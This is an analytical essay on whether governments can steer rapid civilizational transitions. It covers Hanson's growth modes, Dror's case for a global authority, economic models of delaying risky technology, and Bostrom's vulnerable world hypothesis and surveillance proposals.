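# Can governments steer abrupt changes in society? State capacity, global governance and the limits of both

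## What a phase jump is and what steering one would involve

Political science, economic history and the study of global risk all address whether anyone can direct a society's move to a new way of living when the move takes years instead of generations. The question arises because new technologies can change how people work, feed themselves and fight faster than legislatures, courts, schools and treaties normally adjust. Some writers think only governments could steer such a change, and only with much stronger powers than they have today. Others expect more from markets, voluntary associations and many small adjustments, or fear the powers that steering would need.

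The term "phase jump" has no settled definition. Here it means a change in a society's basic way of living that is much faster and larger than the changes its institutions were built to handle. Two writers have used related terms. The political scientist Yehezkel Dror wrote of a "rupture" in human history in *Priming political leaders for fateful choices* (2014). Nafeez Ahmed described a "planetary phase shift", in which the whole system of humans and the earth changes into a new one, in the Club of Rome's *Civilisation could leap into a new era of superabundance* (2025). The definition used here is deliberately relative. A parliament that needs ten years to pass a factory law and make it work can cope with a change that takes sixty years, but probably not with one that takes five.

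Most inventions do not cause a phase jump. The economist Robin Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) that nearly all innovations, even writing and computers, arrive within an economic era without changing its growth rate. World output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and no single technology of those decades changed that growth much.

Electricity is harder to classify. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) ranks technologies by how broadly and how extremely they change society. Nuclear weapons transformed one domain, warfare, while electricity changed almost every part of life. Farming and industry did that too, and industry also sharply shifted measures of human progress, such as health and wealth. All these changes are "practically irreversible" in the paper's sense, meaning that no group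 could undo them, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced. On this ranking, electricity falls one step short of a phase jump, but the boundary is a matter of degree.

A crisis can be just as violent without replacing a society's way of living. According to *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025), the Black Death of 1347 to 1351 made labour scarce and upset the social order but did not permanently alter systems of government. Survivors still lived by farming. Writing, by contrast, changed society deeply but spread over centuries, slowly enough for institutions to develop around it.

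### The two past jumps

Farming and industry are the usual examples of phase jumps, and the main attempt to quantify them is Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). Hanson started with a series of world output that the economic historian Brad DeLong had derived from population estimates, which was possible because income per head hardly changed before modern times, so output rose with population. Hanson replaced the oldest estimates with newer ones based on genetic evidence, which gave him 54 data points covering two million years. He then looked for a handful of steady growth rates that would together reproduce the data.

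An economy that grows at a steady rate doubles at fixed intervals, so the doubling time is enough to describe each "mode" of growth. Hanson's preferred fit has three modes, and the 2008 essay gives rounder figures for the same eras.

| Growth mode | Doubling time in the preferred fit | Doubling time in the 2008 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years |
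| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years |

The two figures for industry differ because 6.3 years is the doubling time of the new component alone. In the preferred fit, that component overtakes the older economy only in 2020, and the economy as a whole was doubling roughly every 15 years when Hanson wrote. The fit implies a doubling time of about 13 years for the first two decades of this century, but world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, by the figures in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. The 15-year figure, which Hanson also obtained from an alternative fit with four modes, is therefore safer. At that rate, industry grew about 60 times as fast as farming, and farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting.

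Hanson also estimated how abruptly each mode gave way to the next. The formula for combining their outputs is (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), where x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new. When a equals 1, this is plain addition. A large a makes the transition abrupt, while a value near zero makes it long and gradual. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson attributes the difference to the fact that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology was used in farming.

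Hanson's essay in IEEE Spectrum estimates that the switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries. Each was abrupt only compared with the economy before it, which had taken even longer to double once. A jump completed within years would have no precedent, though Hanson expects machine intelligence to cause one, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats the prospect as something to plan for. The historical cases are therefore better evidence of how large a phase jump can be than of how institutions would cope with a very fast one.

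Researchers also dispute whether separate modes existed at all. Roodman fitted much the same history with one continuous process, in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger because more people produce more ideas for others to copy. In his preferred estimate, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy to the power 0.55, so an economy ten times as large tends to grow about three and a half times as fast. Plotted on suitable scales, the two revolutions shrink to "gentle undulations" along a line. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, found the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with continuous acceleration, and thought that perfect information might reveal a mixture. Hanson conceded in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on foragers and early farmers are poor. The dispute matters a good deal for forecasting the next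 jump but less for defining one, since institutions built for a farming society had to deal with factories whether growth sped up abruptly or gradually.

Doubling times measure growth in the total size of an economy, and for most of history a larger economy meant more people who were hardly any richer. DeLong's graduate course notes, *WEEK 2* (2026), describe the farmers who replaced foragers as shorter, sicker and less equal than their ancestors. A jump can therefore raise output and still leave people worse off for several thousand years.

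No government steered either jump as a whole. Farming began about ten thousand years ago, long before there were states. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* points out that even when city-states emerged in Mesopotamia, almost everyone else lived in societies without state-level institutions. The countries that industrialised did have governments, which shaped the change partly through nineteenth-century reforms of labour law and market regulation, but none of them set out to produce an industrial revolution. Roodman remarks that people "hardly" foresaw either event, and Hanson wrote in 2008 that economists still did not know precisely how and why the industrial revolution arose.

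Makrehchi concludes from this history that past disruptions were rapid "but still governable", because societies eventually absorbed them into new norms and institutions. But by Makrehchi's own account, governance took decades to catch up with the printing press. A society that absorbs a change after the fact has survived it, which is a lower standard than steering it.

### What steering requires

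To steer a change is to deliberately alter its direction, order, speed or consequences, rather than just react to it. A ban on one line of research alters the direction. A rule that a vaccine must exist before laboratories may work on a pathogen alters the order, and a cap on licences alters the speed. Unemployment pay enacted before layoffs begin alters the consequences. Dror's later book, *Steering Human Evolution* (2020), calls for regulation of science and technology that could endanger the human species.

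All of these measures depend on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions through money, staff, information, law and enforcement. A state that collects most of an income tax has more of this capacity than one that collects only a tenth of the same tax. Broadstreet's *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* follows the sociologist Michael Mann in defining state capacity as the ability to attain intended policy goals, and explains it largely by access to fiscal and informational resources. Economics Observatory's *What is state capacity and why does it matter* describes a shift of attention towards the ability to adopt policies, implement them and "course-correct". The ability to course-correct may matter most in a phase jump, since nobody will have rules that fit a way of living that does not yet exist.

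Cognitive capacity is the part of state capacity that allows a government to notice, understand and foresee events, and to choose well. A health ministry that recognizes a new disease from its first few dozen cases has it. A government can have cognitive capacity without the capacity to act, as when its scientists understand a danger but it lacks the inspectors to do anything about it. The reverse is also possible, since a government with excellent tax offices and police can thoroughly enforce a mistaken policy.

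Many effects of a phase jump are externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on someone other than the person or firm that causes them. The standard example is a factory whose smoke harms the neighbours' lungs while the owner keeps the profit. Externalities are the usual economic argument for government action, because the owner has little reason to consider the harm to the neighbours.

When the smoke crosses a border, dealing with it becomes a matter of global governance, meaning the rules, bodies and practices by which states and others handle problems that no single state can contain, with or without a world government. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases is an example, and Dror cites its politics to show that present arrangements are inadequate. Such agreements run into a collective action problem, in which all would gain from cooperating but each gains more by leaving the effort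 to others. Fishing fleets that share a sea can all want a smaller total catch and still all keep fishing. Dror expects the same problem with dangerous technology, because even if most firms held back, some would see good money in supplying the customers the others had refused.

### Preventing catastrophe and limiting social costs

People who call for steering may have either of two aims, which require different powers. One is to prevent catastrophe, which here means harm on the scale of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls civilizational devastation. He defines this as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The other aim is to limit the social harms short of catastrophe that rapid change causes, such as lost work, early death, displacement and broken communities.

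A single failure to prevent a catastrophe may be final. If a system of controls has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any given year, the chance of at least one failure over fifty years is about 40 per cent. That would be a very good record for an unemployment office but a terrible one for controls on a pathogen that could kill a billion people, because nobody could use the failure to design better controls. Prevention therefore has to work the first time, and it has to reach the people least willing to comply. This is why Dror wants regulation of the most dangerous knowledge and tools to apply globally "without exceptions", backed by surveillance and enforcement, and accepts the resulting limits on state sovereignty and freedom of research.

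Governments can address social costs by trial and error. If a retraining scheme does not get people back to work, the government will see this in the figures within a few years and can try wage subsidies instead. Countries can also try different remedies and copy what works. This requires tax revenue, competent offices, reasonably honest statistics and a political system in which the people who bear the losses can make themselves heard, but not a global authority or advance knowledge of every danger. Makrehchi divides AI policy along similar lines. He lists capability thresholds, independent audits, staged deployment and international coordination for extreme risks, and reskilling, wage insurance and competition policy for economic disruption.

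The division is less clean in practice. A government can correct a bad policy, but it cannot give back the years a worker lost to it. Some outcomes well short of catastrophe also become very hard to reverse, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, like many others, call lock-in. Their mild example is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878 and is still used by most typists although better layouts exist. A surveillance system that a state sets up to prevent catastrophe could also become locked in, and the prevention would then cause lasting social harm. Still, an argument that governments need sweeping powers because one mistake could end civilization does not justify the same powers for managing unemployment. Nor does a good record on factory safety prove that governments could stop a single determined group from releasing a virus.

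There are four positions on steering. Dror assigns the task to governments, joined in a much stronger global regime. Bostrom has set out a case for going further on enforcement, with preventive policing and effective global authority as safeguards against civilizational devastation. Defenders of markets, civil society and dispersed adaptation doubt that any central authority could know enough to steer well. Others would build capacity now and hold it ready for a crisis that makes large reforms possible. The four positions differ on how fast the change would come, whether governments could understand it in time, how well governments have limited social harm in the past, whether states can bind one another, and whether anyone can keep the necessary powers in check.

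## Dror's case that only governments can steer

Yehezkel Dror (1928–2026) argued for almost forty years that only governments can steer a change of this size, and that hardly any existing government is fit to do so. He left Vienna for Palestine as a child, joined the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1957 and helped found the policy sciences, the study of how governments make decisions and how they could make better ones. He also worked at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, and advised Israeli prime ministers, so his low opinion of politicians was based partly on first-hand experience.

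Dror outlined this case in *The Global Capacity to Govern* (1982), where he held that national governments were the only bodies with enough influence to create a new international order, although their abilities were limited and some of them meant harm. In *The Capacity to Govern*, which he presented to the Club of Rome in 1994 and later published as a book, he argued that industry and civil society, however important, cannot make up for a government's inability to shape the future, because only government is democratically entitled to do that. *Avant-Garde Politician* (2014) described the leaders and the global authority he wanted. His essay of the same year on priming political leaders condenses that book into nine propositions, and *Steering Human Evolution* (2020) restates the case as eighteen theses.

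Taken together, these works make an argument in five steps:

1. Humanity has acquired the power to transform or destroy itself.
2. Too few scientists, firms and states will hold back voluntarily.
3. Only governments are both entitled and able to give orders that bind everyone.
4. Present governments are unfit for the task.
5. Leaders, institutions and the global order therefore need rebuilding.

On the first step, Dror distinguishes dangers by how easily people could undo them. He thinks climate change may be reversible, for instance through geo-engineering. He is more afraid of synthetic biology, which might let fanatics alter viruses in "kitchen laboratories". His example of a relatively benign problem is the disruption of labour markets by robots and artificial intelligence, which he thinks will make present ideas of employment obsolete.

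In the third step, Dror argues that governments are entitled to command because they hold office under law, and able to because, in well-ordered states, they have a monopoly on large-scale force. He adds that only political leaders can create global institutions with binding powers. He grants that scientists and entrepreneurs also shape the future, but says they cannot forbid what others do.

A government can issue an order and still not get the intended result. In *The capacity to govern*, a commentary on the 1994 report, the Union of International Associations (UIA) recalls the British politician Tony Benn's remark that he had all the levers of power before him and discovered that they were not really connected to anything. Dror argues by elimination, which at best establishes that steering is impossible without governments, not that even rebuilt governments could do it.

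### The reasons against relying on voluntary restraint

Dror regards most proposals for coping with dangerous technology as pipedreams. He lists his reasons, mostly in a sentence or two each, and they vary a good deal in strength.

Dror doubts that self-regulation would work because he is sure that a considerable number of scientists and developers would ignore any code of ethics, some on their own initiative and others because governments or firms pressed or paid them. He gives motives for breaking a code, but he names no code that failed in this way and does not estimate how many people would break one. That number matters because some codes can tolerate more violations than others. A code on engineered viruses may fail completely if one laboratory in a hundred ignores it, whereas most workers would still get notice of layoffs if one employer in a hundred ignored a code requiring it.

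The best of these arguments is that some firms will free-ride by selling what others have refused to. It requires only that a few sellers care more about money than about the danger, so it doesn't depend on pessimism about human nature in general. It also explains why restraint may get harder as it spreads, because every firm that withdraws leaves more customers to those that stay.

Dror expects cooperation between states to break down because their interests and values conflict. In support, he argues that leaders who divert resources to the future of humanity risk losing the next election. That is a plausible reason for cooperation to be scarce, but it does not show that cooperation must fail. The Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a counterexample.

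Dror's case against coalitions of the willing is close to a tautology. He writes that no coalition can impose the necessary measures on the unwilling without a strict global regime. But a coalition strong enough to impose them would already be such a regime, or the beginning of one. He also does not consider partial measures, such as refusing to sell laboratory equipment to countries that stay outside the coalition. Elsewhere in the essay, he treats one such coalition, a Chinese-American duopoly joined by "some willing powers" after a calamity, as a less unlikely route to global government than world democracy.

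Dror's only evidence against mass movements is their failure to bring about adequate measures on greenhouse gases. This is weak support, because it is an analogy from a single case and movements that failed to secure adequate measures may still have secured some. He dismisses global social networks because he thinks they lack lasting power and manipulated networks counteract them. He gives no evidence for these claims or for his estimate that global democracy is at least a century away.

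One of the reasons Dror lists also weakens the case for his own solution. He says many non-state groups cannot be controlled even when states are willing to control them, since most operate in failed states and only brute force can contain the fanatical ones. If so, compulsory rules would also fail against them, unless a global regime had far more force than today's states and the will to use it.

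### What a firm leaves out of its sums

The free-rider argument is about firms that break an agreement. Economists have a more general reason to expect trouble, which applies even to law-abiding firms that have made no agreement.

Suppose a firm can earn 100 million dollars from a new product, but the product has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs the public 50 billion. The expected harm is 500 million. But the firm is worth only 1 billion, so if the accident happens, it will go bankrupt after paying for only 2 per cent of the harm.

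| | The firm's calculation | Society's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $100 million | $100 million |
| Expected harm | $10 million | $500 million |
| Net | +$90 million | −$400 million |

The firm goes ahead even if nobody in it is wicked or misinformed. A firm that keeps the whole gain G and bears a share s of the expected harm H will launch whenever G is greater than sH, but the launch is worthwhile for society only when G is greater than H. If s is 2 per cent, the firm would accept an expected harm of up to fifty times its gain.

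A government can close the gap with a tax of 490 million dollars, or by requiring insurance for the full damage. Both remedies require the authority to tax or compel, which supports Dror. But an ordinary national government has that authority, so the example shows a need for global authority only if the firm can move to a country that imposes neither remedy. The result also depends on the firm keeping all the gain. Where customers or imitators get most of the benefit, a firm may do too little, and economists who study innovation more often worry about that.

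### Why slower adoption can be better

The example leaves out time, so it also leaves out the option of waiting to find out whether a product is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model that option in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, each sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

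Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster, but people learn by waiting. Each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming at all. A planner who wants the best result for society should switch a sector to the new technology only once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. Where the technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

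The left side is the extra output from switching now, with Q_N for the new technology and Q_O for the old. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the value of everything lost from then on. It depends on the damage δ, measured as a multiple of the sector's output, the growth rates g_O and g_N of the two technologies, and society's discount rate ρ.

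Delay is worthwhile only because some sectors could not undo a mistaken adoption. If sectors could always switch back, η would be zero, the right-hand side would be zero too, and the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20 per cent initial probability of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a one-in-two chance of being stuck. The discount rate is 4 per cent. The old technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the new one at 2.6 per cent. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of one has fallen to about 8 per cent. In a sector where a disaster would do damage worth three times the sector's output, switching at that point would raise output by 13 per cent, but the expected loss would still equal 44 per cent of the old output. The planner should wait until about year 35 to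 switch that sector. Adoption across the whole economy takes about 40 years.

If the new technology grows at 3.8 per cent instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption here for two reasons. A faster-growing technology can do more damage later, and most of its benefits lie so far in the future that a few years' delay loses relatively little. The result holds only after an initial period and only where the damage would exceed the benefits. In sectors with small potential damage, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

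Private firms face the same condition but count their own losses instead of society's. In the sector just described, a firm that counted only half the damage would switch after about 24 years, more than a decade too early. Sectors may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

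A tax set separately for each sector would correct both errors, but the government would need to know in detail what damage each sector could do. A uniform tax delays adoption without changing its order. A cruder alternative is to bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it has a record of safety, and there is always some version of this rule that improves on leaving firms alone.

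This supports the second step of Dror's argument, that people left to themselves will move too fast. It supports the other steps much less, because the model's planner estimates probabilities correctly, knows roughly which sectors are dangerous and acts on that information. Dror argues in the fourth step that real governments do none of this well.

The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors adopt. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, showed how important this assumption is. Suppose that harms come to light only through use, and that a technology yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 60 per cent chance of also doing damage of 2 in each. Using it in the first period has an expected value of −0.2. But if that use reveals whether the technology is harmful,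 and society can still abandon it, there is a 40 per cent chance of a safe benefit of 1 in the second period. Even if a planner values that later benefit at only 0.9, the whole trial is worth 0.16, so it makes sense to go ahead in order to find out.

When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that an optimistic planner should slow down and a pessimistic one may want a limited trial. Which assumption fits depends on the technology. Researchers can learn a lot about a drug before it goes on sale, but the effect of a social media algorithm on millions of people may not appear until millions use it.

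In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people can learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it. Their regulator doesn't know what a firm knows or exactly how far the firm's interests differ from society's. The rule with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far the firm may expand the technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in, and the firm may go more slowly without penalty. This is easier for a government than setting the correct tax for every sector, but someone still has to set and enforce the cap.

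### What Dror asks of governments

For the most dangerous technologies, Dror wants a global regime of surveillance and enforcement, which goes well beyond taxes and speed limits. Bostrom argues for something similar.

*Avant-Garde Politician* sets out a constitution for this regime. According to Marien's summary in *Humanity-Craft for New Epoch Leaders*, a Global Authority of 16 members would have a surveillance system and a monopoly on all weapons of mass killing. A council of 16 eminent people would check its power and serve as a science court, and there would be a separate constitutional court. Dror calls this a "circumscribed" Leviathan. It would deal with the survival of the species and the control of human enhancement, and leave most ordinary government to states. He thought something like it was probably necessary for a couple of generations.

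The case for a global regime is that a country acting alone can slow down only so much before others overtake it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, quantifies this limit for advanced AI. In Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and a rival needs about a year to catch up, so a cautious leader has at most 30 months. Getting the monthly risk of catastrophe below a fixed ceiling takes at least 17 months of safety research, even with all computing power devoted to it. If that research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no policy could both meet the deadline and keep risk below the ceiling. A global regime could remove the deadline, which exists only because the rival is outside the regulator's reach, but extra time would not help if safety research were useless.

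The regime would limit research and state sovereignty and reduce citizens' privacy. On human enhancement, Dror leans towards banning any research that might affect the future of the species, with a stronger version of today's research ethics committees supervising the ban.

He asks just as much of politicians. He thinks nearly all of them lack the qualities the task requires, because they care too little about humanity as a whole, understand too little and lack the will to act on what they do understand. At a minimum, he wants them to grasp the main trends in science and technology, but his dealings with senior politicians in many countries gave him the strong impression that few did. He was well placed to judge the politicians he met, but his impression of them is weak evidence for a claim about nearly all political leaders.

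Dror's remedies include longer terms, an end to money's influence on campaigns, better advisory staffs and university courses that prepare people for high office. By 2020 he wanted leaders chosen on merit as well as public support. He also accepted that they would sometimes have to deceive. *Avant-Garde Politician* has a chapter on "public interest Machiavellianism", and Marien lists camouflaging necessary but unpopular action among the book's strategies.

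This is hard to reconcile with the third step of the argument. Dror ruled out firms and civil society partly because only government has a democratic right to shape the future. But he also thought that world democracy was at least a century away, so his Global Authority would have no world electorate. Its right to rule would have to come from the national governments that set it up, some of which are not democracies, and from leaders who may have hidden their actions from their own voters.

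### Catastrophe as a teacher

Dror did not expect leaders or the public to accept any of this in normal times, because the dangers seem hypothetical and far off, people are grateful for what science has given them, and nationalism and vested interests stand in the way. He saw almost no sign of the necessary support. In 2014 he thought major calamities would probably be needed to prompt change, and the last of his theses in 2020 is titled "contained catastrophes are our best chance". He described the coronavirus pandemic as a foretaste.

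Dror's theory of reform depends on the disaster being "contained". It has to be bad enough to change minds but small enough to leave working institutions behind. Nobody gets to choose its size, so the theory relies on luck where Dror thinks humanity can't safely do so. An engineered virus that kills a million people might produce the regime he wanted, but one that kills a billion might leave nobody able to set it up.

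It is also a prediction about politics that could be wrong, since a frightened public may turn to nationalism instead of global government. Dror wanted designs for global institutions ready in advance, called for early steps such as reform of the United Nations, and insisted in 2014 that political leaders could be improved without waiting for a calamity.

### Elites, experiments and consensus

The UIA's commentary, published in its *Encyclopedia of World Problems*, remains one of the more detailed critiques of the 1994 report. Dror doesn't respond to it by name in his later works, but they contain answers to some of its points.

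The UIA commentary first criticizes Dror's reliance on elites. It argues that existing elites choose new members by criteria they set themselves, and may exclude other kinds of ability without noticing. Such elites can come to resemble the Soviet nomenklatura, the class of officials who held the good posts and looked after one another. The commentary blames complacent elites for much of the present trouble and proposes a public register of leaders' promises, so that voters could compare them with what the leaders did.

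Dror answers part of this by arguing that a small minority shapes the future in any case, so it is better to have a competent one. He roughly guesses that at most about ten thousand people, including scientists, entrepreneurs, artists and politicians, have a significant influence on the future. He adds that measures from above need massive support from below to last. Neither point settles who would judge competence. If leaders need merit as well as votes, someone has to define merit, and the existing elite are best placed to do so. Dror's only answer to who would guard the guards is that innovative institutions could be designed for the purpose.

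The UIA also complains that a report calling for imaginative policy has almost nothing about social experiments. It wanted many small communities to try different forms of government and work and share a record of the results, and it thought the search for a single best model was part of the problem. Dror's later scheme makes some room for this, since states would keep most of their functions and societies could choose their own ways of flourishing. He could fairly add that nobody can run a trial of human extinction. That answer works for engineered viruses, but it doesn't justify neglecting experiments with employment, where Dror himself expected upheaval and a failed scheme in one town would do limited harm.

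The UIA's third objection was to Dror's desire for a global consensus. It argued that people plainly don't agree on basic values, and that the values called universal are often Western. It saw little evidence that consensus and resolute action go together in turbulent times, and pointed to the international failure in Bosnia. It preferred arrangements that let people work alongside one another despite their disagreements.

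By 2014 Dror had conceded much of this. He denied that the world had the shared values needed for reasoned agreement, and proposed enforcing a short list of rules on those who would not accept them. That may be defensible for weapons that could kill millions, since few people openly claim a right to build them. It is harder to defend for human enhancement, where Dror wrote that people must agree on new values before enforcement, that they would disagree deeply, and that he could not realistically imagine a forum entitled to settle the disagreements. He still wanted whatever rule emerged to be enforced worldwide.

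## The case for global authority and preventive policing

Dror calls for a global regime because of the failings of politicians, while Bostrom's concern in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is technology. Bostrom considers what would happen if someone invented a cheap way to destroy cities, or a weapon that favoured whoever used it first, and concludes that the present world order probably could not cope. He describes more intrusive powers than Dror does, but only as what safety would require if his hypothesis is true.

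### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from a huge urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

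Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make civilizational devastation extremely likely, unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's people as devastation. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. He sets the threshold well short of extinction because he wants a harm just bad enough that people who distrust surveillance or world government might accept them to prevent it.

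The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for today's world order, which has three relevant features:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that over 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
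3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom's example of a type 1 vulnerability is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the American government had closed physics departments, the people it dismissed would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. Governments might then have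 tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, though probably only after several cities had been destroyed.

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that energy accounts for little of a nuclear weapon's cost. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion costs roughly $50,000. The difficulty of making fissile material limits who can build nuclear weapons, but other weapons may have no such bottleneck.

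The more damage a technology does per use, the harder it can be to use and still count as a type 1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release.

In a type 2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s, each superpower could expect to retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because its enemy could not find all its submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and each would have had to fear that the other was about to strike. Some forecasters expect AI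 to make a first strike safe. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that it could produce missile defences and cyberattacks strong enough to undo nuclear deterrence.

In a type 2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do a little damage. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". If the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, the world might face 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of the three or so it now expects. No single driver or power station would cause the disaster, and it could happen without anyone intending it.

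A type 0 vulnerability is an accident that nobody foresees. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment turns ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one lithium isotope. An accident counts as type 0 only if the people responsible would have been willing to go ahead even without a rival. If the Manhattan Project had known of a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and had tested the bomb anyway for fear of Hitler, Bostrom would class the result as type 2a.

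### Why slowing technology and changing motives are not enough

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He finds the first two weak.

Halting technology altogether would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic and that the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He is more hopeful about differential technological development, holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people eventually invent everything that can be invented, the order matters, because a vaccine is far more useful a year before an engineered virus appears than a year after. Bostrom would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, since slightly cheaper nuclear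 power would not justify making bombs easier to build. He would encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

This requires some idea of what an invention will do before it exists. Bostrom adapts his urn metaphor by giving the balls textures that hint at their colours. The hints can mislead, because many protective technologies also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that find software flaws, which help both those repairing the flaws and those exploiting them.

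Enforcement is also uneven. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a ban on laser enrichment would restrain companies such as GE and Hitachi, which want it for power stations, much more than North Korea or Iran. The ban might delay peaceful use and leave military use almost unaffected. This is a good objection to a ban with gaps, but Bostrom could cite it as a reason for global enforcement. He concedes that differential development only delays the danger if destruction keeps its advantage however far technology advances.

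The other weak remedy is to change motives. Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from "easy nukes" by only 5 or 10 per cent. He doesn't show the calculation, but a simple model gives similar figures. Suppose the number of willing people needed to devastate civilization could be anywhere from 1 to 10ᵏ, with each order of magnitude equally likely. If R people are willing, the chance that they are enough is log₁₀R/k. Halving R lowers that chance by log₁₀2/k, or about 0.30/k, which is 10 percentage points if k is 3 and 5 points if k is 6.

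Bostrom's figures refer to the share of the original risk removed, rather than the drop in percentage points. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be about 8,000 people worldwide. With k equal to 5, the chance that 8,000 are enough is 78 per cent. Halving their number to 4,000 lowers the chance to 72 per cent, which removes about 8 per cent of the original risk and is in the middle of Bostrom's range. But if only ten people were willing, halving their number would remove 30 per cent of the risk. The argument therefore depends on there being thousands of people willing to cause destruction, and Bostrom offers no data to show that there are.

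Changing motives would help more with "safe first strike", because only a few governments would have to become less hostile. Bostrom remarks that the scenario would be much less alarming between Finland and Sweden. He is again pessimistic about changing motives to prevent "worse global warming". He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent of annual income might be enough to tempt half the world's people into a slightly harmful act. If people became twice as altruistic and it took 2 per cent to tempt them, this would prevent disaster only if the saving were between 1 and 2 per cent.

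### Watching everyone

That leaves policing and global governance. Policing would have to be almost perfect to protect against "easy nukes". If 8,000 people each made one attempt and the police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, eight would succeed. A civilization could survive the loss of eight cities, but not eight releases of a pathogen that kills billions. The threat of punishment would not deter people willing to die.

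Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everyone wears a tag around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones and given the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software analyses the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone.

He says that at 140 dollars per person per year, the system would take less than 1 per cent of world output. That is true only if output per head is above 14,000 dollars. In 2019 it was roughly 11,400 dollars at market exchange rates, so the system would have cost about 1.2 per cent of output. Adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, output per head was nearer 17,500 dollars, so the share was 0.8 per cent. The adjusted figure is more suitable for local officers' wages than for cameras and chips, which cost much the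 same everywhere. By 2025 output per head at market rates had risen to around 14,000 dollars, partly through inflation, which puts the cost at about 1 per cent.

Bostrom's claim is therefore about right, but the 140 dollars is a supposition about future prices, not an estimate. The burden would also be heavier than the world average in poor countries. Where output is 1,000 dollars a head, the system would cost 14 per cent of output, so complete coverage would require richer countries to pay.

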